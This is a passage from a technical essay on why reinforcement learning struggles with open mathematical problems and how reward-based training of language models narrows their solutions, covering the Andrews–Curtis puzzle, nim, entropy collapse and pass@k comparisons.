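Mathematics also has no opponent that improves along with the model. A model soon solves an easy exercise every time and may never solve an open problem, and it gets no training signal from a problem it always solves or always fails. Researchers can partly make up for this by generating practice problems of suitable difficulty.

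Failures in mathematics are hard to tell apart. An attempted proof earns a reward of 0 whether the statement is false, the approach is hopeless, or the approach is right but one step is missing. In chess, a loss for White is a win for Black, but a failed proof doesn't show that the statement is false. A learner can also look for a counterexample, but that takes a second search, which may fail too.

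The value of a half-finished proof is also hard to estimate. A chess player who is a queen ahead usually wins, so even a crude count of the pieces helps predict the result. A mathematician who splits a theorem into ten lemmas and proves nine may find that all the difficulty is in the tenth. Proof assistants check each step as the prover writes it, and Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Hump Problem*, count this as a useful signal that some other mathematical searches lack. However, the check only confirms that a step is valid, and a step can be valid without helping to complete the proof. AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system for formal proofs, trains a network to estimate how promising an unfinished proof is.

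Proofs can also have any length. Garud (2026) reported in *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben* that an AI system's argument for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out for human readers, and that even its originator did not yet fully understand it. A training run has to limit the length of each attempt, which excludes any longer proof. No general rule can calculate a safe limit from the length of the statement. With such a rule, one could test mechanically whether a statement has a proof by checking every proof up to the limit, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such test exists.

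### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* describes an attempt to apply AlphaZero's method to a language model. The attempt ran into two of these problems. The researchers prompted the model to mark separate reasoning steps with tags, so that each branch of the search tree was a step rather than a single token. They used a pretrained value model to guide the search for answers to a set of training questions, then trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

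The first problem, they write, was that "unlike chess, where the search space is relatively well-defined", generating text involves an exponentially larger one. To keep the tree manageable, they limited how far the search could extend each node, and the model sometimes got stuck in local optima, solutions better than their neighbours but not the best available.

Limiting how many continuations a search samples can exclude the step it needs. If the search samples at most eight continuations of each step, and the model produces the needed one 1% of the time, the tree has only about an 8% chance of containing it. More simulations won't find a missing step, however good the value estimates are. AlphaZero never had this problem, because its tree could contain every legal move.

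The second problem was the value model, which guided every step of the search, so its quality directly affected the answers. The developers found it inherently difficult to train one that could judge individual steps. They attributed AlphaGo's success to a value model that improved as training went on, and they couldn't reproduce that improvement with text.

The developers report that tree search can improve answers when a pretrained value model guides it, but they could not use it to keep improving the model. They warn that their failure doesn't show that tree search can't produce good reasoning models, and they give no figures that would show how close it came. Other researchers returned to using tree search during training later that year, in *DeepSearch* (2025).

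### A mathematical puzzle with twelve moves

Shehper and colleagues chose a mathematical problem with a short list of moves, the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, which has been open since 1965. Reinforcement learning should do well on such problems if an unlimited choice of moves were the only obstacle.

The conjecture belongs to group theory, but it can be stated as a puzzle about two strings made of the letters x and y and their inverses, x⁻¹ and y⁻¹. A letter cancels when it stands next to its inverse. Four of the twelve moves attach one string, or its inverse, to the end of the other. The remaining eight put a letter in front of a string and that letter's inverse behind it. The goal is to reduce the strings to the single letters x and y.

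For example, a puzzle might start with the strings xyx⁻¹ and xy. Putting x⁻¹ in front of the first string and x behind it gives y. Adding the inverse of this string to the end of xy gives xyy⁻¹, which simplifies to x, so the puzzle is solved in two moves. The conjecture says that a solution exists whenever setting both strings equal to 1 forces x and y to equal 1.

The researchers' agent found a solution with 1,546 moves. With 12 options at each move, there are 12^1546 sequences of that length, or about 10^1668.

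Shehper and colleagues tested several methods on 1,190 starting pairs from a family of possible counterexamples. Breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences before any longer ones, solved 278. Greedy search, which always continues from the shortest pair of strings found so far, solved 533. Each search could visit up to a million positions.

The reinforcement learning agents used PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. The best agent solved 431 pairs with a limit of 200 moves per attempt and 402 with a limit of 400. Greedy search had already solved all of these. An agent with a limit of 2,000 moves solved only 219, although its training had not finished. A longer limit allows longer solutions but makes it harder to work out which moves contributed to a success.

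The researchers then raised the limit gradually during a single training run, from 200 to 1,200 moves, so the agent could learn on easy cases before attempting long ones. This agent solved two pairs that greedy search had missed. Its solutions took 205 and 1,085 moves, and the strings had to grow to a total length of about 30 before they shrank. Greedy search is bad at finding such detours because it tries shorter strings first.

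Fagan and colleagues, many of whom worked on both studies, report that AlphaZero's method did worse than PPO on this problem. Like chess, the puzzle has a fixed list of moves and exact rules, but it has no opponent, and an agent can keep making moves indefinitely without any sign that it is failing. Both research groups used modest computing power by the standards of large AI companies, so these results don't show what the methods could do at a much larger scale.

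The reward also gave the agent limited information about its progress. The agent received 1,000 points for a solution and, at each step before that, lost points based on the total length of the strings. But the researchers capped the loss at 10 points per step to keep training stable. The two newly solved pairs started with total lengths of 17 and 19, so the agent lost the same 10 points at nearly every step until it was close to a solution.

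### Easy cases, impossible cases and little in between

Some of the difficulty lies in the individual cases. Fagan and colleagues ran an improved greedy search on the same 1,190 pairs and solved 604 of them within 10,000 positions. Raising the limit to 1 million positions solved only 36 more, and raising it to 10 million solved none of the remaining 550. They call this a "two-hump" distribution because most cases are either easy or too hard for the search to solve.

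A learner improves most on problems it can solve some of the time, and this puzzle has few of them. In chess, self-play automatically produces games at the right level. With a Rubik's Cube, one can adjust the difficulty by scrambling a solved cube a little or a lot. Fagan and colleagues report that scrambling does not work for this puzzle. Scrambling the solved strings almost always produces an easy problem, and when they scramble a famous unsolved pair, their programs bring it back to the same pair.

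Some solvable cases may also have solutions too long for any program to write out. The mathematicians Martin Bridson and Boris Lishak proved that, for certain pairs, the number of moves needed grows faster with their total length than any ordinary exponential. By Shehper and colleagues' rough version of the bound, a total length of 13 corresponds to at least 65,536 moves, and a length of 16 to at least 2^65536. Nobody knows whether the unsolved pairs in the test are of this kind, or whether some have no solution at all.

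A pair's appearance is a poor guide to its difficulty. One of the two pairs the agent solved differs from another pair by a single letter, x⁻¹ in place of x. That other pair was still unsolved when Fagan and colleagues published in June 2026, and it is equivalent to the shortest potential counterexample to the conjecture. A value network trained on one pair would have to learn that this small change greatly affects difficulty.

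### Larger steps

Shehper and colleagues proposed giving the agent "supermoves", which combine several basic moves into one action, much as a mathematician uses a lemma without proving it again. One known set of supermoves solves a certain pair in two steps, while the shortest solution using only basic moves takes 14.

Their first version took sequences of moves from the agent's own solutions and added them to its list of options. It worked best when they added several sequences at once, mixed common ones with very rare ones, and later removed some. Even then, the improvement was modest. Every new option makes each choice harder, so adding sequences helps only if they save enough steps.

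Fagan and colleagues got much better results from a kind of supermove called a substitution. It inserts one string into the other at a point where at least one pair of letters cancels. It also treats each string as a ring, so two strings count as the same if moving letters from the front of one to its back produces the other. With substitutions, greedy search visited at most 614 positions to solve the 533 pairs that had previously required up to a million.

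Reinforcement learning improved too:

| Method | Pairs solved out of 1,190 |
|---|---|
| Earlier PPO agent, basic moves | 457 |
| PPO with substitutions and a new network, best of five runs | 591 |
| The same with extra training problems, best of five runs | 610 |
| Greedy search with substitutions | 640 |

The jump from 457 to 591 came from two changes made together, since the new network was built to handle rings. In a separate comparison, an agent whose network had this symmetry built in solved 588 pairs on average, and one that first converted each pair to a standard form solved 563.

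The PPO agents found shorter solutions than greedy search did, especially for hard pairs, because they learned when it was worth making the strings longer for a while. They did not solve any pair that greedy search had failed to solve.

The choice of moves also shows why counting sequences is a misleading measure of difficulty. The agent's solution of 1,085 basic moves contained stretches of moves that cancelled out, and removing these left 381. By the formula used above, this shrinks the search space from about 10^1171 to 10^411, even though the puzzle is no easier. Many sequences also lead to the same position, so a search that recognises positions it has already seen does far less work than the count implies.

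### Testing whether size is the cause

Other board games test more directly whether a large search space is what makes reinforcement learning fail. Shogi, or Japanese chess, has about 10^71 possible positions, far more than chess, and *Learning to Play* notes that the same AlphaZero design mastered both. Go has about 10^170. AlphaZero passed the leading shogi program after 110,000 training steps, AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind Go program, after 165,000, and Stockfish at chess after 300,000. The Go result shows that a program can master a game with over 10^120 times as many positions as chess. The step counts don't rank the games by difficulty, because the opponents were not equally strong relative to the best possible play.

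Silver and colleagues point to features of Go that suit a neural network. Its rules are the same everywhere on the board, and a move simply places a stone. In chess, the rules for a pawn depend on where it stands, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Go was therefore in some ways a more natural fit for the method than chess, even though it is the larger game.

Nim is the opposite case. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Ten piles of up to seven counters each allow 8^10 positions, or about a billion, which a computer can check completely. The winning strategy is also simple. A player writes the size of each pile in binary and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is losing. Otherwise, that player can win by making a move that leaves every count even. For piles of three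 and two, written as 11 and 10, the right move is to take one counter from the larger pile.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on nim and found that learning slowed dramatically as the board grew. The agents became proficient only with fewer than ten piles. On sufficiently large boards, their move choices and value estimates were no better than random guesses. Changing the training settings helped little.

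Nim has a short list of moves, a certain end, a clear result and an opponent of equal strength. According to Zhou and Riis, it is difficult because a partial view of a position usually gives no information about who is winning. Suppose there are three piles of at most seven counters and the third is hidden. If the visible piles have five and three counters, the player to move is losing only if the hidden pile has six. Whatever the sizes of the visible piles, exactly one of the eight possible sizes of the hidden pile makes the position lost, so seeing two piles doesn't help the player judge who is winning.

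In chess and Go, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead. A network can therefore begin with crude patterns that are right slightly more often than chance. These patterns improve the search slightly, the search produces better training targets, and the network improves. In nim, there may be no such pattern to start from.

Chess contains small problems of the same kind. Zhou and Riis set up a position that imitates nim with piles of three and two, and gave it to LCZero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its policy gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But its value network correctly evaluated the positions after both moves, and the search settled on the winning move almost at once. Search can correct a network that is sometimes wrong, partly because averaging over many positions tends to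 cancel out its errors, but averaging doesn't help when the estimates contain no information.

The difficulty of nim depends on how the position is presented to the learner. A program given the column counts would only need to check whether they were all even. Similarly, using substitutions as moves made the Andrews–Curtis puzzle much easier to search. In both cases, someone who understood the problem supplied the better description.

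| Problem | Possible positions | Fixed list of moves | Opponent | Can crude patterns guide the search? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 10^47 | yes | yes | yes | superhuman |
| Go | about 10^170 | yes | yes | yes | superhuman |
| Nim | about 10^9 with ten piles of up to seven | yes | yes | hardly | proficient with fewer than ten piles |
| Andrews–Curtis | unlimited | yes | no | in easy cases | 610 of 1,190 pairs |

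A fixed list of moves is not enough for this kind of learning, even with an opponent. The learner also needs some way to tell whether an unfinished attempt is going well, and a supply of problems that it can solve some of the time. In chess and Go, the positions give clues about how the game is going, and self-play provides the problems. The size of each step also matters, because larger steps can shorten a search that would otherwise be too long.

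Size still matters when these clues are missing, as it did with the silent ten-dial lock. An agent can play well on a small nim board by examining nearly every continuation, but this becomes impossible as the number of piles grows.

General mathematics probably lies between chess and nim. DeepSeek's pretrained value model could improve a search for answers, so unfinished solutions to ordinary problems must contain some evidence of whether they will succeed. That evidence may be much weaker for open problems, which have no finished solutions for a value model to learn from.

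## How rewarding success concentrates a model on fewer solutions

Reinforcement learning may also make a model less likely to find solutions it could already produce. According to this second argument, each reward makes the model more likely to repeat the solution that earned it, and its most common solutions earn most of the rewards. Correct but unusual solutions then become rarer, even though the checker accepts them. This may not matter on a single problem, but a later, harder problem may need the unusual method.

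### Two correct solutions

Suppose a model writes correct solution A 10% of the time, correct solution B 1% of the time, and wrong solutions otherwise. In eight attempts, it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9^8) of writing A at least once and an 8% chance (1 − 0.99^8) of writing B at least once.

A language model computes its probabilities with the softmax function. Each option i has a number z_i, its logit, and its probability is

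π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same amount to the logits of A and B would multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so A would stay ten times as likely as B. The policy gradient adds different amounts. A small increase in A's logit raises A's probability at a rate of π_A(1 − π_A) and lowers B's at a rate of π_A π_B. The expected reward is J = π_A + π_B, so

∂J/∂z_A = π_A(1 − π_A) − π_A π_B = π_A(1 − J)

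and, in the same way,

∂J/∂z_B = π_B(1 − J)

With J = 0.11, this gives 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.089 for A and 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.0089 for B. Both solutions earn a reward of 1, but A's logit rises ten times as fast because the model writes A ten times as often.

As A pulls ahead, its advantage grows. The following figures come from the exact gradient, so they contain no sampling noise, with all wrong answers counted as one option.

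| Success rate | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ratio of A to B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (start) | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.55 bits |
| 50% | 48.2% | 1.8% | 26 | 1.11 bits |
| 90% | 88.9% | 1.1% | 77 | 0.56 bits |
| 99% | 98.6% | 0.4% | 254 | 0.12 bits |

B gains at first because it takes up some of the probability that the wrong answers lose, then shrinks as A grows. If training had kept the original ratio of A to B, A would have ended at 90% and B at 9%. If the wrong answers are instead a great many separate texts, each very unlikely, B ends at about 0.01%.

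The expected reward is 0.99 whether B ends at 9% or at 0.4%, so the objective does nothing to restore B. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) state more generally that any policy giving all its probability to correct answers has the highest possible expected reward, whether it always writes the same solution or spreads its probability evenly over every correct one.

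A real language model assigns logits to individual tokens rather than whole answers, but the same calculation applies at the token where A and B diverge, if both continuations are equally likely to succeed. The result also depends on the update rule. Another rule, the natural gradient, corrects for how likely each option is, and in this example it would raise both logits equally and keep the ratio at 10.

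### Luck in the samples

Actual training estimates the gradient from a handful of attempts, so each update depends partly on chance. In groups of eight, A appears without B 53% of the time, and B appears without A only 4% of the time. When a group contains one A and seven failures, GRPO gives A a score of +2.65, and B gets no update of its own.

Chance can determine which of several equally likely solutions a model concentrates on. Lochab and colleagues trained a softmax policy small enough that they could observe every probability exactly. Three of its possible outputs were correct. When all the outputs started out equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever correct output happened to appear more often in the samples, and the policy ended up concentrated on that output.

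They describe the loss of a solution as irreversible once its probability falls far below 1/K, where K is the number of attempts per group. This is true more in practice than in principle, since B would still earn a reward if it appeared. But when the model succeeds 99% of the time, all eight attempts succeed in 92% of groups, and GRPO then gives every attempt a score of zero. In a group with seven successes and one failure, a success that happened to use B would score only +0.38.

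### What the drift penalty preserves

In theory, the penalty for drifting away from the base model prevents this narrowing. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that the whole objective, reward minus penalty, equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*), which is largest when π is the same as π\*.

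A and B earn the same reward, so this formula multiplies both probabilities by the same amount, and their ratio stays at 10 for any positive β. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives A about 91% and B about 9%. Mroueh's calculation for GRPO also keeps the ratio fixed. The narrowing therefore comes from the way training approaches this ideal, and a small β makes it worse.

A small β does little to preserve B. A policy that always succeeds and keeps the ratio of A to B at 10 has a divergence from the base model of log(1/0.11), or 2.21. A policy that always writes A has a divergence of log(1/0.10), or 2.30. The objective multiplies the difference, about 0.095, by β. At DeepSeek-AI's setting of 0.001, losing B altogether lowers the objective by about 0.0001, while one success is worth 1. Each time DeepSeek-AI updated the reference, the new reference also included any narrowing up to that point.

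With β = 1, however, even the ideal policy would solve this problem only 25% of the time. Some researchers drop the penalty altogether. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), for example, omits it on the grounds that its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or counterproductive.

The form of the penalty also matters. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* that the penalty averages over the trained policy's own answers, so a solution the policy has almost stopped writing contributes almost nothing to it. Measurements in *ReCo* (2026) show that distance from the base model is a poor guide to variety. GRPO and a modified version of it moved a 1.5-billion-parameter model similar distances from its base, but final entropy was 0.04 with GRPO and 0.16 with the modified version.

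### Interference between problems

A and B are solutions to one problem, but a model uses the same parameters for every problem it learns. An update for one can therefore change its answers to another. Nguyen and colleagues show that, after a small training step on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of answer y′ to problem x′ changes by about

η · s · ⟨ ∇log π(y | x), ∇log π(y′ | x′) ⟩

where η is the size of the step and s is the score of answer y. The bracket is the dot product of two gradients. If it is positive, rewarding one answer also makes the other more likely, which is how practice on one problem can help with another. If it is negative, rewarding one answer makes the other less likely, which the researchers call negative interference. With a dot product of −0.5, a score of 2.65 and a step of 0.01, the other answer loses about 1.3% of its probability. Thousands of such updates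 can add up.

Most of these updates come from problems that the model already solves often. A problem that it almost never solves produces few updates of its own, so little offsets the interference from updates on other problems. Nguyen and colleagues call the result "winner-take-all".

To measure the effect, they trained Qwen and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they had each base model write four answers to each training prompt, and they tracked the probabilities of those answers during training. As training went on, each update had a larger effect on answers outside the current batch. The base model's correct answers became less likely, even as average accuracy rose. But they tracked the exact text of each answer, so some of the decline may reflect changes in wording.

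A change in how the Qwen models solved problems is harder to explain by wording. These models reason sometimes in code and sometimes in prose. Prose was more accurate on the training problems at the start, and by the end of training the models had largely switched to it. On a separate test called Minerva, code had been more accurate, and after the switch the models did worse on the problems that suited code.

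*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) tests the influence between problems more directly, though in a different kind of training, where the model rewards itself without correct answers to check against. Removing a direction of change that the problems shared prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The paper also describes a protective influence between problems, so sharing parameters can help preserve what a model has learned.

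### Why entropy falls

Researchers usually detect narrowing by a fall in entropy. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the average token entropy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from about 0.25 to almost zero during GRPO training, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar collapse at step 30 in a model learning to use a search tool.

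Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain when entropy falls and when it rises. If an update changes the logit of each possible next token v by Δz(v), the entropy at that position changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(v), Δz(v) )

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the more likely tokens are also the ones whose logits rise most. Entropy therefore falls when training rewards a likely token or penalises an unlikely one. It rises when training rewards an unlikely token or penalises a likely one. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared 44 pairs of successive checkpoints, and the formula predicted the direction of the change in 42 of them.

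In the example with A and B, entropy doubles as a rare success becomes common, then falls as training reinforces a solution that already dominates. The rise is mostly absent in language models. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, probably because a pretrained model already favours many of the tokens that lead to success.

The formula also helps reconcile two accounts of how penalising failures affects a policy. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding successes sharpens a policy and penalising failures promotes exploration. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes part of the entropy loss to suppressing wrong reasoning. Both effects are possible because penalising a mistake spreads probability over other options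 if the mistake is common, but concentrates probability if it is rare.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy* also identifies a separate cause, the limit GRPO usually places on how far a token's probability can move while it reuses one batch of attempts. The limit is often about 20% in either direction, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Removing the upper limit increased entropy. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues saw almost the same collapse when they made only one update per batch, in which case the limit has no effect.

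### What the loss of entropy costs

Cui and colleagues found a simple relationship between entropy H and test performance R:

R = −a · e^H + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and its training data. Performance rises as entropy falls, but it can't exceed b − a, the formula's value at zero entropy. The researchers trained eleven models from four families, with no drift penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain. For a 73% loss of entropy, the formula also gives 76% of the gain if entropy starts at 0.3 and ends at zero, whatever the values of a and b. With constants fitted to the first 36 steps, the formula predicted performance over the next 200 to within about 1%.

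A close fit does not prove that lost entropy causes the gain or the later plateau, since training changes entropy and performance together. The ceiling also applies only to the training methods that produced it. When Cui and colleagues limited the updates on tokens with the highest covariance, entropy stayed higher and the models performed better.

Very low entropy would stop learning under GRPO because nearly identical attempts tend to earn the same reward, and a group of attempts with equal rewards provides no training signal. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), the test score of a model trained with GRPO levelled off at about step 175, just as its entropy fell to nearly zero.

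*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a more severe case. A model trained to imitate worked solutions for 5.8 passes through the data began reinforcement learning with low entropy and wrote almost identical attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt fell from 8.5% to 2.0% between steps 50 and 200, while a model trained for only one pass kept improving until about step 250. Variety at the start of reinforcement learning can therefore matter as much as the training method.

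### Whether training can reach new answers

Some researchers argue that training mostly shifts probability among answers the base model could already give. A model's support is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. *On the Limits of RLVR* describes a proof that training mainly preserves the base model's support, which would limit the trained model's ability to discover answers outside that set.

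Taken literally, this rules out very little, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text is in the support both before and after training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *The Invisible Leash* and instead compare reasoning boundaries, the sets of questions each model solves at least once, often with thousands of attempts per question.

By this measure, a model gains the ability to solve some questions through training and loses the ability to solve others. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which was trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, and its base model both solved 2,388 of 3,404 questions. Only the trained model solved another 48, and only the base model solved another 175. Some of these differences are due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average has a 37% chance of missing it in any given set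 of 8,192. But if the two models were equally capable, chance alone would produce similar numbers of gains and losses.

Wu and colleagues conclude that training mainly makes existing successes more reliable. Their results do not establish a fixed boundary, because the trained model lost fewer than four questions for every one it gained. The results fit the example with A and B, where training changes how often each solution appears but never makes either impossible.

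### When losing entropy is harmless

A model that makes fewer mistakes has less entropy, and so does one that settles on a standard way of writing its proofs. Neither change removes a useful method. Yu and colleagues therefore divide the entropy of a model's answers into parts:

H(all answers) = H(right or wrong) + p · H(right answers) + (1 − p) · H(wrong answers)

where p is the success rate. They set aside answers that reach the right result by faulty reasoning, and divide the entropy of the remaining right answers into the choice of strategy and the wording of each strategy. Only a loss of entropy in the choice of strategy removes an alternative method.

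Total entropy does not always reveal this loss. In the example with A and B, it is 0.55 bits when the success rate is 11% and the policy nearly always fails, and 0.56 bits when the success rate is 90% and the policy nearly always writes A. The entropy among right answers alone falls from 0.44 bits at the start to 0.04 bits at a success rate of 99%. It would have stayed at 0.44 bits if training had kept the ratio of A to B at 10.

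Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen models with six methods each and found that total entropy was a poor guide to accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet it raised the larger model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 36% to 71%. On the same questions, failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models, though the difference was within the margin of error for two. Removing errors would therefore remove some of the entropy. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) also reports that performance peaks at an intermediate level of entropy.

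Token entropy can rise while the final answers become less varied. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's training raised token entropy from 0.44 to 0.52 but cut the entropy of final answers from 1.30 to 0.66, while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Most of these questions have only one correct answer, so some of the drop in answer entropy is expected as accuracy improves.

Still, Yu and colleagues found some loss of strategies in every trained model they could assess. They measured it with an effective number of strategies, which gives rare strategies less weight than common ones. The trained models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of the base model's number. With GRPO, the smaller model kept 94.2% and the larger one kept 89.6%.

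A model can keep a high percentage of its effective number of solutions and still lose a rare strategy. In the example, B is already rare at the start, so the effective number is only 1.36. At a success rate of 99%, it has fallen to 1.03, which is 76% of its starting value. Losing B completely would still leave 74%.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also found less variety among correct answers alone, so the removal of errors can't directly explain the difference. After GRPO, a Qwen model scored lower on three measures of variety in all six problem sets. Its equation-variety score fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on grade-school problems, but only from 0.48 to 0.44 on olympiad problems.

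In Yu and colleagues' study, models that kept more strategies also tended to solve more problems when given 64 attempts at each. The rank correlation was 0.81 across six versions of the smaller model and 1.0 across five versions of the larger one. The researchers call this association exploratory because they trained each version only once and used a single model family.

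## Whether trained models solve fewer problems when given many attempts

If training removes rare but useful solutions, a trained model should solve fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported this for mathematics, programming and questions about images. Many researchers took the result as evidence that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Experiments in 2026 confirmed part of the result but also showed how much it depends on how long models are trained and how researchers test them.

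### The crossing curves

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues started with Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection whose developers had used GRPO on grade-school and competition problems and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added two trained models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six test sets ranged from grade-school problems to the 2024 AIME.

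Each trained model and its base received the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The temperature was 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely to be chosen. A top-p setting of 0.95 limited sampling to the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Yue and colleagues drew between 128 and 1,024 answers to each problem, depending on the test.

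If c of n answers to a problem are correct, the estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The estimate is the chance that k answers chosen at random from the n include a correct one. A problem with one correct answer in 128 therefore counts as half solved at k = 64 and fully solved at k = 128.

The trained models solved more problems with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the AIME, the especially strong trained models led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but lost that lead as k increased.

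The base and trained models solved mostly the same problems. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. In a published sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues found the same general pattern in programming and image tests. The programming tests used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 coding problems and a stronger 14-billion-parameter model. The image tests used a model trained on geometry diagrams.

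### The reasoning behind rare successes

A base model might reach a correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems in the grade-school set that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

The researchers first removed AIME problems that the base model sometimes answered correctly without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. They then examined the hardest of these that each model solved. The base model had valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but they give no sign that luck helped the base model more than the trained one.

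Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. They measured this with perplexity,

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) )

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and P is the probability the base model gives to each token y_t, given the problem x and the text so far. Lower perplexity means that the base model finds the text more predictable. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model's repertoire.

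The perplexity test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model to each problem. Perplexity also averages over the whole answer, so one improbable idea may barely change it. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains one token that the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, although the base model would need about a million attempts to produce it at that point.

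### Algorithms, longer training and distillation

To test whether the choice of algorithm mattered, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems with PPO, GRPO and four related methods. On 821 test problems from the same source, accuracy rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, stayed close to the base model's 69.1%, ranging from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the six methods scored slightly above the base model, and on an easier set of 500 problems all six did.

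These small differences don't show a general loss of reach. The loss became clear when GRPO training continued:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points. Over those 300 steps, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, so most of the later improvement did not carry over to new problems.

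Sampling 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 during training improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. A drift penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is further evidence that a weak penalty doesn't reliably preserve variety.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate answers written by a stronger "teacher" model, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, and the distilled model solved more problems at every number of attempts k. The teacher supplies solutions that the student might never have sampled, but this requires a teacher that can already solve the problems.

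### Repeating the comparison in 2026

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model failed before training and solved afterwards. The base model had failed them when it always chose its most likely next token. When the researchers instead drew 64 samples for each problem, it solved all 29, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt, so most of these problems were never far beyond its ability. The result is clear for easy problems but gives little evidence about hard ones.

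Verma compared Qwen3-14B with a version trained for 200 steps, using 30 competition-style problems. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had missed. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but acknowledges that 30 problems are too few for a precise estimate and that a different long-training recipe might do better.

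In comparisons this small, two curves can cross by chance. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, points out that the estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k can't establish a crossing. Yang's test examines the whole curve at once and confirms a crossing only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some smaller k and significantly behind at some larger one.

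Yang applied this test to four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues used, with a new set of 1,000 problems and a limit of 8,000 tokens. All four curves crossed, at values of k between 25 and 74. Only the 7-billion-parameter model passed the test, and only narrowly. It no longer passed after Yang corrected for the number of models tested.

The other crossings may still reflect real losses, because the test often misses small ones. In Yang's simulations of a similar pair of models, with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, the test for any loss detected the estimated loss 21% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would have required about 8,000 problems.

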